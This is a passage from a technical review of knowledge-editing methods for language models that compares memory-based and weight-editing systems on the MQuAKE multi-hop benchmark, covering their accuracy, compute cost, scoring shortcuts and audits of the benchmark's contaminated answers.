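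Some of the ALEX results are impossible, so they need checking before anyone relies on them. With Llama-2-7B, PokeMQA plus ALEX has a hop-wise accuracy of 36.80% and a multi-hop accuracy of 33.43%. Hop-wise accuracy can't be the higher of the two, because a chain is entirely correct only if its final answer is correct. The next column also contains 36.80%, as a multi-hop score, so this is probably a copying error. Wang, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless use the figure as evidence that small models struggle to turn correctly retrieved facts into a correct answer. The smaller search also saves little time at this scale, since comparing a few thousand vectors is much faster than one call to a language model. It would matter more with millions of edits.

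### Storing only the edits, or every fact

GWalk and KEDKG store only the edits and rely on the model for all other facts. GMeLLo also stores unedited facts, using Wikidata. This should help most when an edit leads to an entity for which the model can supply few facts. In the WALL-E case, a full graph could supply James Watt's employer, while an edit-only system would need the model to supply it.

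Chen and colleagues tested GMeLLo's two halves separately. The text half gives the model the question and the most similar edit sentences, while the graph half only queries Wikidata. The table shows accuracy on the counterfactual subset with GPT-J.

| Active cases | Text only | Graph only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 43.3% | 76.3% |
| 100 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 53.4% |
| 1,000 | 14.3% | 43.3% | 49.5% |
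| 3,000 | 12.2% | 43.3% | 49.0% |

The text half works well when the memory contains only the relevant edits, but its accuracy drops sharply as irrelevant ones are added. The graph half scores the same throughout, apparently because the graph always contains the edits from all 3,000 cases. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to the graph, because edits from other cases make the marked answers incorrect for 998 cases in this subset.

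Even so, 43.3% is low for a system with access to nearly every fact in the benchmark. Many of the remaining failures must come from translating language into triples, since an error there can make the program follow the wrong link even when the graph is complete. Vicuna, for example, often reversed the direction of a relation, turning "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" into a triple that made *Misery* the author of Dawkins.

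The experiment shows that a graph lookup works well with a large memory, but it doesn't show that storing unedited facts is worthwhile, because GMeLLo differs from the text half both in using a graph lookup and in storing unedited facts. Testing that would require running the same plans with the full graph and with a graph of only the edits, where the model supplies the missing facts.

Such a test would need facts from somewhere other than Wikidata. MQuAKE's correct answers come from Wikidata, so a system that looks up unedited facts there is using the same source as the benchmark's answers. Zhong, Lu and colleagues raise this concern about two other systems, and it applies equally to GMeLLo. GMeLLo also queries live Wikidata, which has changed since the benchmark was created, so rerunning it could give different results.

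Keeping all the facts also takes a lot of work. The corrected version of MQuAKE-CF has only 7,252 distinct edits with all 9,171 cases active, whereas Wikidata contains billions of triples. Somebody has to keep the unedited facts current and make sure updating them doesn't undo an edit. Zhong, Lu and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that one well-maintained graph could serve every model, without a separate list of edits for each. But then most of the work is database maintenance, and the language model mainly translates questions into queries.

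Facts with several correct values are also a problem for a full graph. GMeLLo's query returns only one result, so if a person has had three employers, it may not return the one the question is about. Some facts don't fit into triples at all. Zhong, Lu and colleagues give the example of asking which actor in a Marvel film has the same initial for both names. No ordinary graph has a relation for that, and adding more triples wouldn't help.

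For most builders, storing only the edits is the better starting point. A full graph makes sense mainly where an organisation already maintains one for other reasons, such as a register of staff or products. Builders could also compromise by storing a few basic facts about each new entity that an edit introduces. This would take little extra work, though none of these papers tests it. For example, an edit making Andy Burnham prime minister could be stored with the names of his spouse and birthplace. The system could then answer the most likely follow-up questions even if the model's training data didn't mention him.

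## Applying edits in a single pass, and what each method costs

Systems that work hop by hop call the base model several times for each question. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* reports how long this takes on MQuAKE-2002, the clean set, with all edits active. The accuracy figures are for Llama-3-8B, so the times presumably are too. The last column is the time divided by the accuracy.

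| System | Seconds per case | Input tokens per round | Output tokens per case | Accuracy | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 7.2 | 756 | 172 | 14.3% | 50 |
| DeepEdit | 18.1 | 1,254 | 108 | 17.8% | 102 |
| PokeMQA | 5.4 | 589 | 92 | 36.8% | 15 |
| IRAKE | 14.6 | 1,859 | 84 | 55.2% | 26 |

PokeMQA is faster and more accurate than MeLLo, and IRAKE is faster and more accurate than DeepEdit, so the choice is between PokeMQA and IRAKE. IRAKE takes 9.2 seconds longer per case than PokeMQA but gets about 18 more cases right in every 100.

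PokeMQA takes little compute because a small scope detector, rather than the base model, decides whether an edit applies. MeLLo generates a lot of output because it writes tentative answers and checks them for contradictions. DeepEdit repeatedly prompts the base model to check candidate sentences, and IRAKE searches, chooses an edit and rewrites the question in every round.

The output counts don't explain the times, since IRAKE has the lowest count but the second-longest time. Its count of 84 tokens seems too low to include all the rewritten questions, so it may cover only the subquestions and answers. Anyone paying by the token would benefit from measuring IRAKE's full output before choosing it.

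### Paying in advance or at every question

With weight editing, by contrast, the edit is slow and the answers that follow are fast. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, timed several methods on ten edits with Llama-3-8B, using single-fact questions. CoT2Edit is their own system.

| Method | Time to edit | Time to answer |
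|---|---|---|
| ROME | 210.8 s | 1.55 s |
| MEMIT | 183.2 s | 1.57 s |
| IKE | 0 s | 1.71 s |
| CoT2Edit | 0 s | 1.93 s |
| EditCoT | 0 s | 4.07 s |

MEMIT answers faster than CoT2Edit, but if the answering times are for one question, it would need to answer about 500 questions to make up for its longer editing time. A larger batch of edits would favor MEMIT, because it can write thousands of facts at once. CoT2Edit also needs a single training run of up to four hours, which the table leaves out.

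### Putting the edits in the prompt

The simplest alternative to the loop is to put the edits in the prompt and let the model reason once. IKE (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with worked examples that show when to use a new fact and when to ignore it. People often call the wider family in-context editing, or ICE, although some papers use that name for one method. Wang and colleagues also include MeLLo and PokeMQA in the family.

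The obvious limit on putting the full edit memory in the prompt is its length. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the memory takes up 23,540 tokens, far more than Llama-3-8B's context window of 8,192, though it fits easily in many newer models. It would be about nine times as long as PokeMQA's input for a question that takes about four rounds, but the memory is the same for every question, so a system that caches it would have to process it only once.

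The other option is to search the memory and include only the closest matches. But a search with the whole question can't easily find edits to later hops, as the WALL-E case shows. Wang and colleagues tried a version that retrieved five texts by keyword and gave them to the model with the question. It scored 9.7% with Llama-3-8B on the 3,000-case subset. GPT-4o scored only 12.0% on a sample of 300 cases, since even a stronger model can't use an edit that the search didn't find.

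### Revising a written chain of reasoning

EditCoT, Wang and colleagues' own system, searches with the model's reasoning instead of the question:

1. The base model answers the question from its weights, then writes out reasoning that leads to that answer.
2. The program searches the memory with each step of the reasoning.
3. The base model classifies the retrieved edit as conflicting with the reasoning, supporting it or irrelevant to it.
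4. If there is a conflict, a separately trained editor model rewrites the whole chain to fit the edit, and the program searches again.
5. When no conflict remains, or after four rounds, the base model answers using the final chain.

This method still loops, averaging 3.65 rounds per question compared with 4.33 for PokeMQA. It has a complete chain after every round, so stopping early still produces a sensible answer. On the 3,000-case subset, it scored 35.4% with Llama-3-8B, against 26.1% for PokeMQA. The gap was much larger with Qwen2.5-14B (34.2% against 5.3%) because PokeMQA's prompt worked badly with that model.

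The check in step 3 is worth its cost. Without it, EditCoT's accuracy with Llama on 300 cases fell from 40.3% to 32.3%.

### Training a model to use the facts it is given

Reason-KE works in a single pass. In *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, Wu, Ding and colleagues trained the base model to respond to a list of facts and a question in four stages. The model restates the facts, decides which are relevant, applies those and ignores the rest, and then reasons to an answer.

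The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the training data by writing out these stages for 9,218 questions, given the edits and the correct answers. In 10% of the examples, the list also included irrelevant facts. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the data took about two hours on four A100 GPUs.

The resulting model averaged 90.2% on the 3,000-case subset across three conditions: 93.8% with only the relevant edits in the prompt, 89.2% with a few irrelevant ones added, and 87.5% with more. The paper reports the 6.3-point drop from the first condition to the last as the effect of heavy distraction.

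"Heavy" here means very few facts. The paper's text describes adding up to two irrelevant facts for each relevant one. The average case has two edits, so a typical prompt held about six facts, and the longest held 12. A figure caption instead gives four irrelevant facts per relevant one, which would make the maximum 20. Either way, the prompt always contained every edit the question needed. PokeMQA had to find those edits among nearly 2,800, so the two systems' scores are not comparable.

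The irrelevant facts were at least difficult, because Wu and colleagues chose those most similar to the relevant edits. The written stages matter most when such facts are present. A version trained to give only the answer scored 92.0% without irrelevant facts and 38.4% with the larger number of them.

Reason-KE is also much less robust to irrelevant facts on some questions than its average drop of 6.3 points suggests. In 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, one of the edits in the prompt contains the final answer. Accuracy on those cases barely changed as the researchers added irrelevant facts, falling from 97.1% to 96.7%, which they take as evidence that the model doesn't depend on leaked answers. But the overall scores imply that accuracy on the other 1,148 cases fell from about 89% to 73%. In those cases the last hop has no edit, so the model has to ignore every similar-looking fact in the prompt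 and rely on its own knowledge.

Reason-KE's own knowledge can also be wrong. In one example, an edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. Reason-KE correctly picks out the edit but answers Houston instead of Washington. No edit concerned NASA's headquarters, so this was a mistake about an ordinary fact, although the paper on Reason-KE's successor, *Reason-KE++*, describes it as ignoring an explicit edit.

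### StepKE and CoT2Edit

*StepKE* (Lee, Jung and Lim, 2025) also trains the base model to use the facts in its prompt, but keeps the loop. One model splits the question into subquestions, with a placeholder for each unknown entity. For each subquestion, the program looks up the most relevant fact in a graph of edited and unedited facts, and the trained model answers using that fact and the earlier steps.

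With Llama-3.1-8B, StepKE scored 82.0% on the 3,000-case subset. It scored 73.4% without the special training and only 5.3% without splitting the question. Reason-KE succeeds with a single pass, but it is given all the relevant edits, while StepKE has to find them. This suggests that splitting the question helps mainly with the search, and less with the reasoning.

StepKE also helps show whether storing unedited facts is worthwhile. On the clean set, accuracy was 82.9% with the graph and 64.3% without it. On the hard set, where every hop has an edit, Lee and colleagues describe the graph's effect as "less pronounced", but removing it raised accuracy from 73.9% to 93.5%. If the version without the graph still received the edits, as their explanation implies, the unedited facts lowered accuracy on questions that didn't require them.

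CoT2Edit, from Fu and colleagues, is closer to Reason-KE. It trains the model on written examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in the right format. Some of the training examples give the new fact in a passage of text rather than as a triple. For each question, the program retrieves only the most similar edit, and the model reasons once. CoT2Edit therefore has trouble with questions that need two edits, such as the WALL-E one, as SERAC did.

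CoT2Edit seems to cope well with a large memory. On ConvSent, a test in which the edits change the sentiment of a model's responses on a topic, Fu and colleagues report that its score with Llama-3-8B fell only from 87.3% with 1,000 edits to 85.2% with 10,000, while IKE's fell from 41.2% to 29.3%. ConvSent doesn't include multi-hop questions, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method answers them.

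### Do these methods learn a skill or the answers?

All four systems are meant to learn how to use an edit, so that a builder can add new edits without retraining. The training data supports this better for some systems than for others.

| System | What the training teaches | Source of the training questions |
|---|---|---|
| EditCoT | Rewriting a chain to fit a new fact | HotpotQA, a separate set of multi-hop questions |
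| Reason-KE | Picking out and applying relevant facts | All of MQuAKE-CF, which includes the test cases |
| StepKE | Splitting questions; using supplied facts | MQuAKE-CF for the splitting |
| CoT2Edit | Reasoning from a supplied fact or passage | MQuAKE, its version with passages, and questions built from HotpotQA |

EditCoT's editor needs very little training. With Qwen2.5-14B, training on 50 examples gave 39.0% accuracy on the 300-case sample, compared with 40.3% for all 316 examples. The examples are about unrelated facts, so 50 of them can't have taught the editor much about MQuAKE's edits. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same correct reasoning and used it in PokeMQA, where accuracy fell slightly, from 26.1% to 24.8%.

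Reason-KE's overlap with the test set is more serious, but it probably doesn't explain most of the score. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the model on only 1,000 examples, written by Llama-3-8B, and it averaged 84.8%. Even if all 1,000 were test cases and the model got every one right, it would still need to answer 77% of the other 2,000 test cases correctly to reach that average. Some edits could still appear in both the training and test sets.

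*Reason-KE++* offers cleaner evidence because its first training stage used 718 examples built from CounterFact, a different dataset. After that stage alone, the model apparently scored 81.9% on the MQuAKE subset. A second stage, reinforcement learning on MQuAKE-CF, raised the score to 95.5%.

The best evidence for StepKE comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of ordinary multi-hop questions without edits. StepKE scored 59.8% there, compared with 45.6% for a system that searched once with the whole question, so its way of splitting questions works outside MQuAKE. CoT2Edit did well on several datasets that weren't in its training data, and those results are more informative than its MQuAKE score.

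### Do stronger models still need the loop?

These comparisons can't settle the matter because they use models much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026. Most use models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the strongest models tested are GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024.

The limited evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues ran PokeMQA on DeepSeek-V3 with only the relevant edits in memory. It scored 84.1% on two-hop questions but only 16.0% on four-hop ones, where the much smaller Reason-KE model scored 95.6% in a single pass. A loop can evidently limit a capable model's performance. The comparison doesn't include DeepSeek-V3 with the same edits in an ordinary prompt, so it doesn't show whether a capable model needs either the loop or Reason-KE's training.

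Fu and colleagues tested their approach with and without training on Qwen3-14B, a model from 2025. The approach applied single edits successfully 61.7% of the time without training and 99.0% after it. IKE, which uses no training, reached 84.4% with the same model, so much of the gap comes from the prompt.

A builder could test whether a particular model needs the search loop by running the same cases with only the relevant edits in the prompt, with the full list in the prompt, and with a search at each hop. The run with only the relevant edits shows how well the model reasons with edits when it doesn't have to find them. If the model does nearly as well with the full list, the loop isn't worth the extra computation. If it does much worse with the full list but better with a search at each hop, it still needs help finding the right edits.

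If there are only a few dozen edits, it is sensible to start by putting them all in the prompt, which needs no retriever and so can't miss an edit during search. Tens of thousands of edits are hard to handle without search, and finding the edits that affect later hops takes more than one search. A current model could run these searches itself by calling a search tool while it reasons. This would still be a loop, but without MeLLo's rigid format or fixed number of rounds.

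## Scoring the answers and the steps behind them

A system can score well without using the edits properly. Gu and colleagues ran MeLLo with Llama-2-7B on MQuAKE-T, the set of real changes, with one case active at a time. It gave the right final answer in 97.7% of cases but the right chain of answers in only 0.21%, or about four of the 1,868 cases.

| System and base model | One active: final answer | One active: hop-wise | All active: final answer | All active: hop-wise |
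|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, Llama-2-7B | 97.7% | 0.2% | 62.6% | 4.0% |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 88.1% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| PokeMQA, Llama-2-7B | 75.4% | 60.4% | 74.4% | 60.2% |

MeLLo scores higher on final answers with Llama-2-7B than with the stronger GPT-3.5 when one case is active. Gu and colleagues read the reasoning and found that MeLLo got most of its right answers by a shortcut.

### The Buckcherry shortcut

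In their example, from a run with GPT-3.5, the question is who is head of state in the country that the rock band Buckcherry comes from. MeLLo first generates a subquestion about the band's country of origin and gives the correct tentative answer, "United States of America". The search then returns the stored edit, which names Joe Biden as the US head of state. The model correctly outputs that this edit does not contradict the tentative answer, so it should keep "United States of America" and move on to the subquestion about the head of state. Instead, it gives "Joe Biden" as the answer to the first subquestion and again as the final answer.

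The shortcut works because each MQuAKE-T case has one edit. With one case active, the memory holds a single sentence, and every search returns it. If the edit belongs to the last hop, that sentence contains the final answer. A program that copied the new name from the stored sentence would get all such cases right without reading the question.

With all 96 edits in memory, a search for Buckcherry's country of origin is much less likely to return the sentence about Biden. MeLLo's score with Llama-2-7B falls by 35 points, while PokeMQA's falls by one.

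The same shortcut is available in much of the counterfactual subset, because an edit often contains the final answer. When the memory held edits for only one case, MeLLo with Llama-2-7B scored 33.6% on final-answer accuracy and 9.9% on hop-wise accuracy.

### When the right steps don't match

Hop-wise accuracy catches the shortcut, but it can also reject sound reasoning because it requires the model's path to match the benchmark's exactly. For the question about the continent where Messi's football club is located, the reference path is ⟨Messi, Inter Miami, North America⟩. A model that goes from the club to Miami, then to the United States and then to North America has made no mistake, but its path is marked wrong because it has two extra entries. A model that merges two hops into one subquestion also fails, even if it answers that subquestion correctly.

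Even the Buckcherry answer is open to argument. A lenient reader might accept it because the text names the right country and then that country's correct head of state. But the model never generated the second question, and it got the fact it needed only because nothing else was in memory.

If the marked answers are right, the share of cases with sound reasoning is at most the final-answer accuracy and probably at least the hop-wise accuracy. For PokeMQA with Llama-2-7B, this gives a range of 60% to 75%, which is narrow enough to be useful. For MeLLo, the range is 0.2% to 98%, so someone has to read the transcripts to estimate the share.

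*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* uses 240 two-hop cases with the edit at the first hop and 359 with the edit at the second. It separately scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full question. This helps to locate mistakes and suits weight editing, where there may be no written steps to check.

In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues sort failures by their first error: a badly split question, the wrong edit at an edited hop, an irrelevant edit at an unedited hop, or something else. Counting only the first error is sensible because a wrong answer at one hop usually makes the later subquestions wrong too.

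### When the marked answer is wrong

None of these scores means much if the benchmark's own answer is wrong. Two cases in the original 3,000-case subset show how this happens.

One question is who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. The city is Helsinki, and an edit changes its official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. The other question is who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. That city is also Helsinki, but the edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish.

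Each case makes sense alone. When the edits from both are active, the memory lists Helsinki's language as Black Speech, so the right answer to the Housemarque question is Tolkien. The marked answer is still Shakespeare, so a system that applies the edits correctly is scored as wrong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found contamination in 998 of the 3,000 cases when all edits are active, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues found the same number in a wider audit. They also checked what happens to unedited cases, whose own edits are inactive and whose marked answers are therefore the original ones.

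Their example uses two questions about the actor Kamal Haasan. The first asks for the capital of the country where he is a citizen, and its edit makes him a citizen of the United States. The second asks which continent that country is in. When only the first question's edit is in memory, the second is still scored against its original answer, Asia. A system that uses the edit will answer North America and be marked wrong.

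The table shows how many cases the audit flagged in random samples of different sizes.

| Active cases | Edited cases affected | Unedited cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 (14%) | 2,013 (69%) |
| 1,000 | 265 (27%) | 1,772 (89%) |
| 2,000 | 619 (31%) | 910 (91%) |
| 3,000 | 998 (33%) | None left to affect |

A hundred active cases can affect 2,013 others, probably because MQuAKE's chains use heavily linked entities. A single edit about the United States, for example, can change a step in many questions.

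The audit flags a case if another case's edit changes one of its unedited steps, but this change doesn't always affect the final answer. For example, if the edit had made Haasan a citizen of Japan, the answer would still be Asia. The counts are therefore an upper limit on the number of wrong final answers.

The original protocol scores only the edited cases, so the errors in the last column didn't affect the results that Zhong and colleagues published with MQuAKE, or those of most later papers. This matters for the audit's headline claim that up to 33% or 76% of MQuAKE is corrupted. The 33% refers to the 998 cases, which did affect published scores. The 76% comes from MQuAKE-T with 100 cases active, where 1,421 unedited cases are affected. When all the temporal cases are active and only edited cases are scored, just one case is affected.

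The errors in the middle column also distort comparisons between batch sizes. If every flagged case had a wrong marked answer, a perfect system would score 86% with 100 cases active and 67% with all 3,000. Part of the usual drop in accuracy as the memory grows would then come from these errors rather than from retrieval. Consistent with this, *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that its system, TEMPLE-MQA, lost accuracy faster on MQuAKE than on the paper's own dataset as the batch grew, and attributes this to conflicting edits.

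The audit's count of 672 cases with incomplete questions, like the one about Albert Mohler's religion, is less certain than its other figures. Zhong, Lu and colleagues searched each question for a list of synonyms for each relation, so they would also have flagged a complete question whose wording wasn't on the list. Other errors are rare. Four cases are duplicates, and three contain contradictory edits about who makes the Ford Mustang.

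### Three ways to repair the benchmark

The simplest repair is to delete the contaminated cases, which is how Wang, Chen and colleagues made MQuAKE-2002. This removes the conflicts among edited cases but leaves the incomplete questions. The MQuAKE team's revised subset also removes these conflicts and brings the total back to 3,000 cases. Zhong, Lu and colleagues still found 633 incomplete questions and 17 duplicates in it. With 1,000 cases active, 1,591 unedited cases were contaminated, so the subset isn't suitable for scoring edited and unedited cases together.

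The third repair, masking, keeps all the cases. Before each question, a program finds and hides any edits from other cases that would change one of the question's steps. In the Haasan example, it would hide the edit about his citizenship while the system answers the question about the continent. It never hides more than one edit per step, so the memory stays almost the same size.

Masking suits memory systems because hiding a stored sentence takes almost no time, while a weight editor would have to edit the model again for every question. Zhong, Lu and colleagues therefore also selected 6,334 cases with non-conflicting edits from the full counterfactual dataset, so that one edited model can answer them all.

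Keeping only the cases that don't conflict also changes what the benchmark tests. Only unedited hops can be contaminated this way, so cases with many unedited hops are the most likely to be removed. The figures below are calculated from the published case counts, except those for MQuAKE-2002, which come from rounded averages.

| Version | Cases | Average hops | Share of hops without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
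| Original subset | 3,000 | 3.0 | 33% |
| MQuAKE-2002 | 2,002 | 2.7 | About 19% |
| Authors' revised subset | 3,000 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Masked subset | 3,000 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Conflict-free set | 6,334 | 2.4 | 18% |

In the original subset, 224 four-hop cases have only one edit. The revised subset has 51, and the 6,334-case set has none. The latter two are therefore weaker tests of whether a system leaves unedited facts alone, and they favour systems that apply edits too readily.

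### How much the repairs change the scores

Zhong, Lu and colleagues ran MeLLo and their graph-based method, GWalk, before and after the repairs, using Vicuna-7B with 1,000 counterfactual cases active. The scores after the repairs combine edited and unedited cases, and the earlier scores presumably do too.

| Method | Original subset | Authors' revised subset | Masked subset with rewritten questions |
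|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| GWalk | 36.1% | 41.0% | 57.4% |

The repairs raise a system's score only if it was finding the conflicting edits. If MeLLo misses the edit about Haasan's citizenship, it answers Asia, which counts as right both before and after masking, so MeLLo in effect got credit on the faulty benchmark for missing such edits. GWalk is more likely to find the edit and answer North America, which counts as wrong before masking, so it gains a point when the program hides the edit.

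Wang, Chen and colleagues' results show the same pattern. With GPT-3.5 and all cases active, DeepEdit scored 38.0% on the original subset and 53.7% on MQuAKE-2002, which leaves out the contaminated cases. MeLLo scored 20.0% and 25.1%, so DeepEdit's lead grew from 18.0 points to 28.6.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because the repairs seem to have made the benchmark easier in other ways. In another experiment, with GWalk on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhong, Lu and colleagues fixed only the conflicts between edited cases. With 100 cases active, accuracy on the edited cases rose from 38% to 70%, a gain of 32 cases, although the audit had found only 14 contaminated cases in a sample of that size. With 1,000 active, the gain was 326 cases, and the audit had found 265. Correcting the marked answers can't account for all of these gains, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

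Rewording may also have made the questions easier. Zhong, Lu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B to rewrite every question, including those with nothing missing. On MQuAKE-T with all cases active, MeLLo's score then rose from 30.8% to 44.4%. That is a gain of about 250 cases, but only 233 had incomplete questions and one was contaminated, so at least some of the improvement must have come from cases with neither problem.

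### Before comparing two numbers

Two papers can report "accuracy on MQuAKE" for the same method and mean quite different tests. Four details are worth checking.

1. The dataset version. GWalk's score above varied by 21 points between versions, with the same model and batch size. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* leaves out the original subset because of its conflicts and uses MQuAKE-2002 and the hard set instead, so readers can't compare its scores directly with those in the PokeMQA paper. The repaired datasets have versions as well. Zhong, Lu and colleagues updated theirs after running their experiments, and warn that new runs may give slightly different results.

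2. The batch size, and what the paper means by it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives its main results for one case at a time and puts the larger batches in an appendix. In most papers, a batch of one means that each of the 3,000 cases takes a turn with only its own edits active. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, "1-edit" means that a single case is edited and the other 2,999 are scored unedited. The accuracy on edited cases is then either 0% or 100%, and tells the reader almost nothing.

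3. One phrasing or any of three. Gu and colleagues follow the original any-of-three rule, while Wang, Chen and colleagues use only the first phrasing. Both papers tested MeLLo with the same version of GPT-3.5 on the original subset. With 100 cases active, Gu and colleagues report 40.9% and Wang, Chen and colleagues 29.9%. With all active, the scores are 35.3% and 20.0%. The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap, though the two teams may also have run MeLLo differently.

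4. Whether the score includes unedited cases. Leaving them out can hide a system that applies edits where it shouldn't, but including them in one total can hide the opposite problem. With 100 of 3,000 cases edited, nearly 97% of the total comes from unedited cases. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, DeepEdit with Qwen2.5-7B has a total accuracy of 29.8% in this setting. It got 30.6% of the unedited cases right and only 5% of the edited ones.

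## Accuracy and robustness compared with weight editing

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J and found that the edited model could recall nearly all the new facts but rarely gave correct answers to questions that depended on them. The table shows their results when the edits for one case are applied at a time, from the paper's 2024 revision.

| Method | Edits recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with written reasoning |
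|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MeLLo scored 38.9% with the same base model, GPT-J. Before any editing, GPT-J answered 39.5% of the original questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, so MeLLo was about as accurate with the edited facts as GPT-J had been with the original ones.

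With one case active, MeLLo scores 38.9%, ROME 19.9% and MEMIT 11.8%. MeLLo is usually compared with MEMIT, which it leads by 27 points, but its lead over ROME is 19 points. The paper's table of MeLLo results does not include ROME.

MeLLo's score is also uncertain. With Vicuna-7B and one case active, the current version of the MQuAKE paper reports 38.7%. Zhong, Lu and colleagues reproduce an earlier version's figure of 20.3%, and Gu and colleagues got 22.7% when they ran the system themselves. The revision removed contradictions between cases, but that can't explain the difference when only one case is active. The new subset also has fewer four-hop questions, but the reduction is too small to explain a near doubling. With 20.3%, MeLLo would lead ROME on Vicuna by about 8 points instead of 27.

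MeLLo's lead also shrinks in a large batch. With all 3,000 counterfactual cases active, GPT-J scored 14.2% with MeLLo, 6.1% with MEND and 5.4% with MEMIT. On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, MEND fell from 38.2% with one case active to 4.6% with all of them active, and MeLLo fell from 85.9% to 30.7%. MeLLo's 85.9% is probably due in large part to the shortcut in the Buckcherry example.

### The comparison with newer systems

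Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*. The table shows their results with Llama-3-8B on MQuAKE-2002. The fine-tuned, ROME and MEMIT models all wrote out their reasoning.

| Method | One active: final answer | One active: hop-wise | All active: final answer | All active: hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
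| Fine-tuning | 27.2% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| ROME | 15.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| MEMIT | 18.0% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| MeLLo | 36.6% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepEdit | 40.2% | 12.4% | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| PokeMQA | 48.2% | 33.6% | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| IRAKE | 65.3% | 46.3% | 55.2% | 44.8% |

With all cases active, PokeMQA and IRAKE scored 30 and 49 points higher than MEMIT, respectively. On the hard set, also with all cases active, MEMIT scored 2.3%, PokeMQA 27.2% and IRAKE 40.8%.

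The evidence for MeLLo and DeepEdit is weaker. With one case active, they lead MEMIT by 19 and 22 points on final answers but by only 4 and 5 points on hop-wise accuracy. Most of their extra correct answers therefore followed paths that didn't match the reference, though some of those paths may have been sound.

With one case active, ordinary fine-tuning beats both ROME and MEMIT. Gu and colleagues found the same with Llama-2-7B, where fine-tuning scored 28.2% and MEMIT 15.0%. In both papers, fine-tuning dropped below 3% with 100 cases active. A likely explanation for the one-case result is that the model learned to repeat the new object whatever the question, which would often be correct because one of the edits often contains the final answer. The low hop-wise score is consistent with this explanation, but neither paper tests it.

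The table also seems to mix two test sets. ROME's hop-wise accuracy with 100 cases active is 0.03%, which matches one correct case out of 3,000, whereas one out of 2,002 would be 0.05%. Every ROME and MEMIT score on this dataset fits a total of 3,000 cases, and most are impossible with 2,002. The same is true of MeLLo's scores. Liu and colleagues therefore probably ran these methods on the original subset, which has longer questions and contradictory edits.

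Correcting this would probably change the weight editors' scores little. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran MEMIT with Llama-2-7B and all cases active, and it scored 4.2% on the original subset and 4.8% on the clean one.

The gaps between memory systems depend heavily on the base model. With all cases active, IRAKE leads MeLLo by 41 points on Llama-3-8B but by only 16 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where MeLLo reaches 34.9%. Liu and colleagues tested the weight editors only on Llama-3-8B.

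### How much of the gap comes from the loop?

The methods in these comparisons differ in two ways. A memory system keeps the edits outside the weights, and it also uses a program to guide the model through the question. A model with edited weights usually gets one prompt and one attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested enough methods with Llama-2-7B to roughly separate the two effects. The scores are for the original subset with 100 cases active.

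| Where the edits are | How the model answers | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One pass | MEMIT | 7.9% |
| Prompt | One pass | ICE | 12.9% |
| Memory | Step by step | MeLLo | 16.3% |
| Memory | Step by step | DeepEdit | 27.6% |

ICE here means adding the edits to the start of the prompt. Moving the edits from the weights to the prompt raises the score by 5 points. Adding a loop raises it by another 3 points with MeLLo's design or 15 with DeepEdit's, so a good loop matters more in this test than taking the edits out of the weights. The table has no row for edited weights with a step-by-step program.

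Gu and colleagues nearly supplied it. They gave the edited models a prompt with worked examples of splitting a question, and each model then wrote all its subquestions and answers in one pass.

| Edited Llama-2-7B | Ordinary reasoning prompt | Splitting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, one counterfactual case | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| MEMIT, one counterfactual case | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| MEMIT, all counterfactual cases | 5.6% | 2.3% |
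| MEMIT, one MQuAKE-T case | 36.9% | 30.9% |
| MEMIT, all MQuAKE-T cases | 31.6% | 25.2% |

The splitting prompt helped a little in one counterfactual case and made results worse elsewhere. This is decent evidence that weight editing's problem is not just a poor prompt. But a program could help an edited model more by sending each subquestion in a fresh prompt and wording it like the statement used to make the edit.

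Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this could work well for small batches. When they asked about each fact separately, the MEMIT-edited GPT-J got every fact in the chain right in 91.3% of cases, so with perfect splitting it would complete about 91% of the chains. GPT-J is far from perfect at splitting questions, but MeLLo relies on the same poor splitting. With one case active, an edited GPT-J in a loop could plausibly match MeLLo's 38.9%.

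None of the comparisons above tests this, though doing so would take little more than running MeLLo's code with the search removed. With thousands of edits, I expect the edit memory to outperform weight editing again, because weight editors lose accuracy so quickly as the batch grows.

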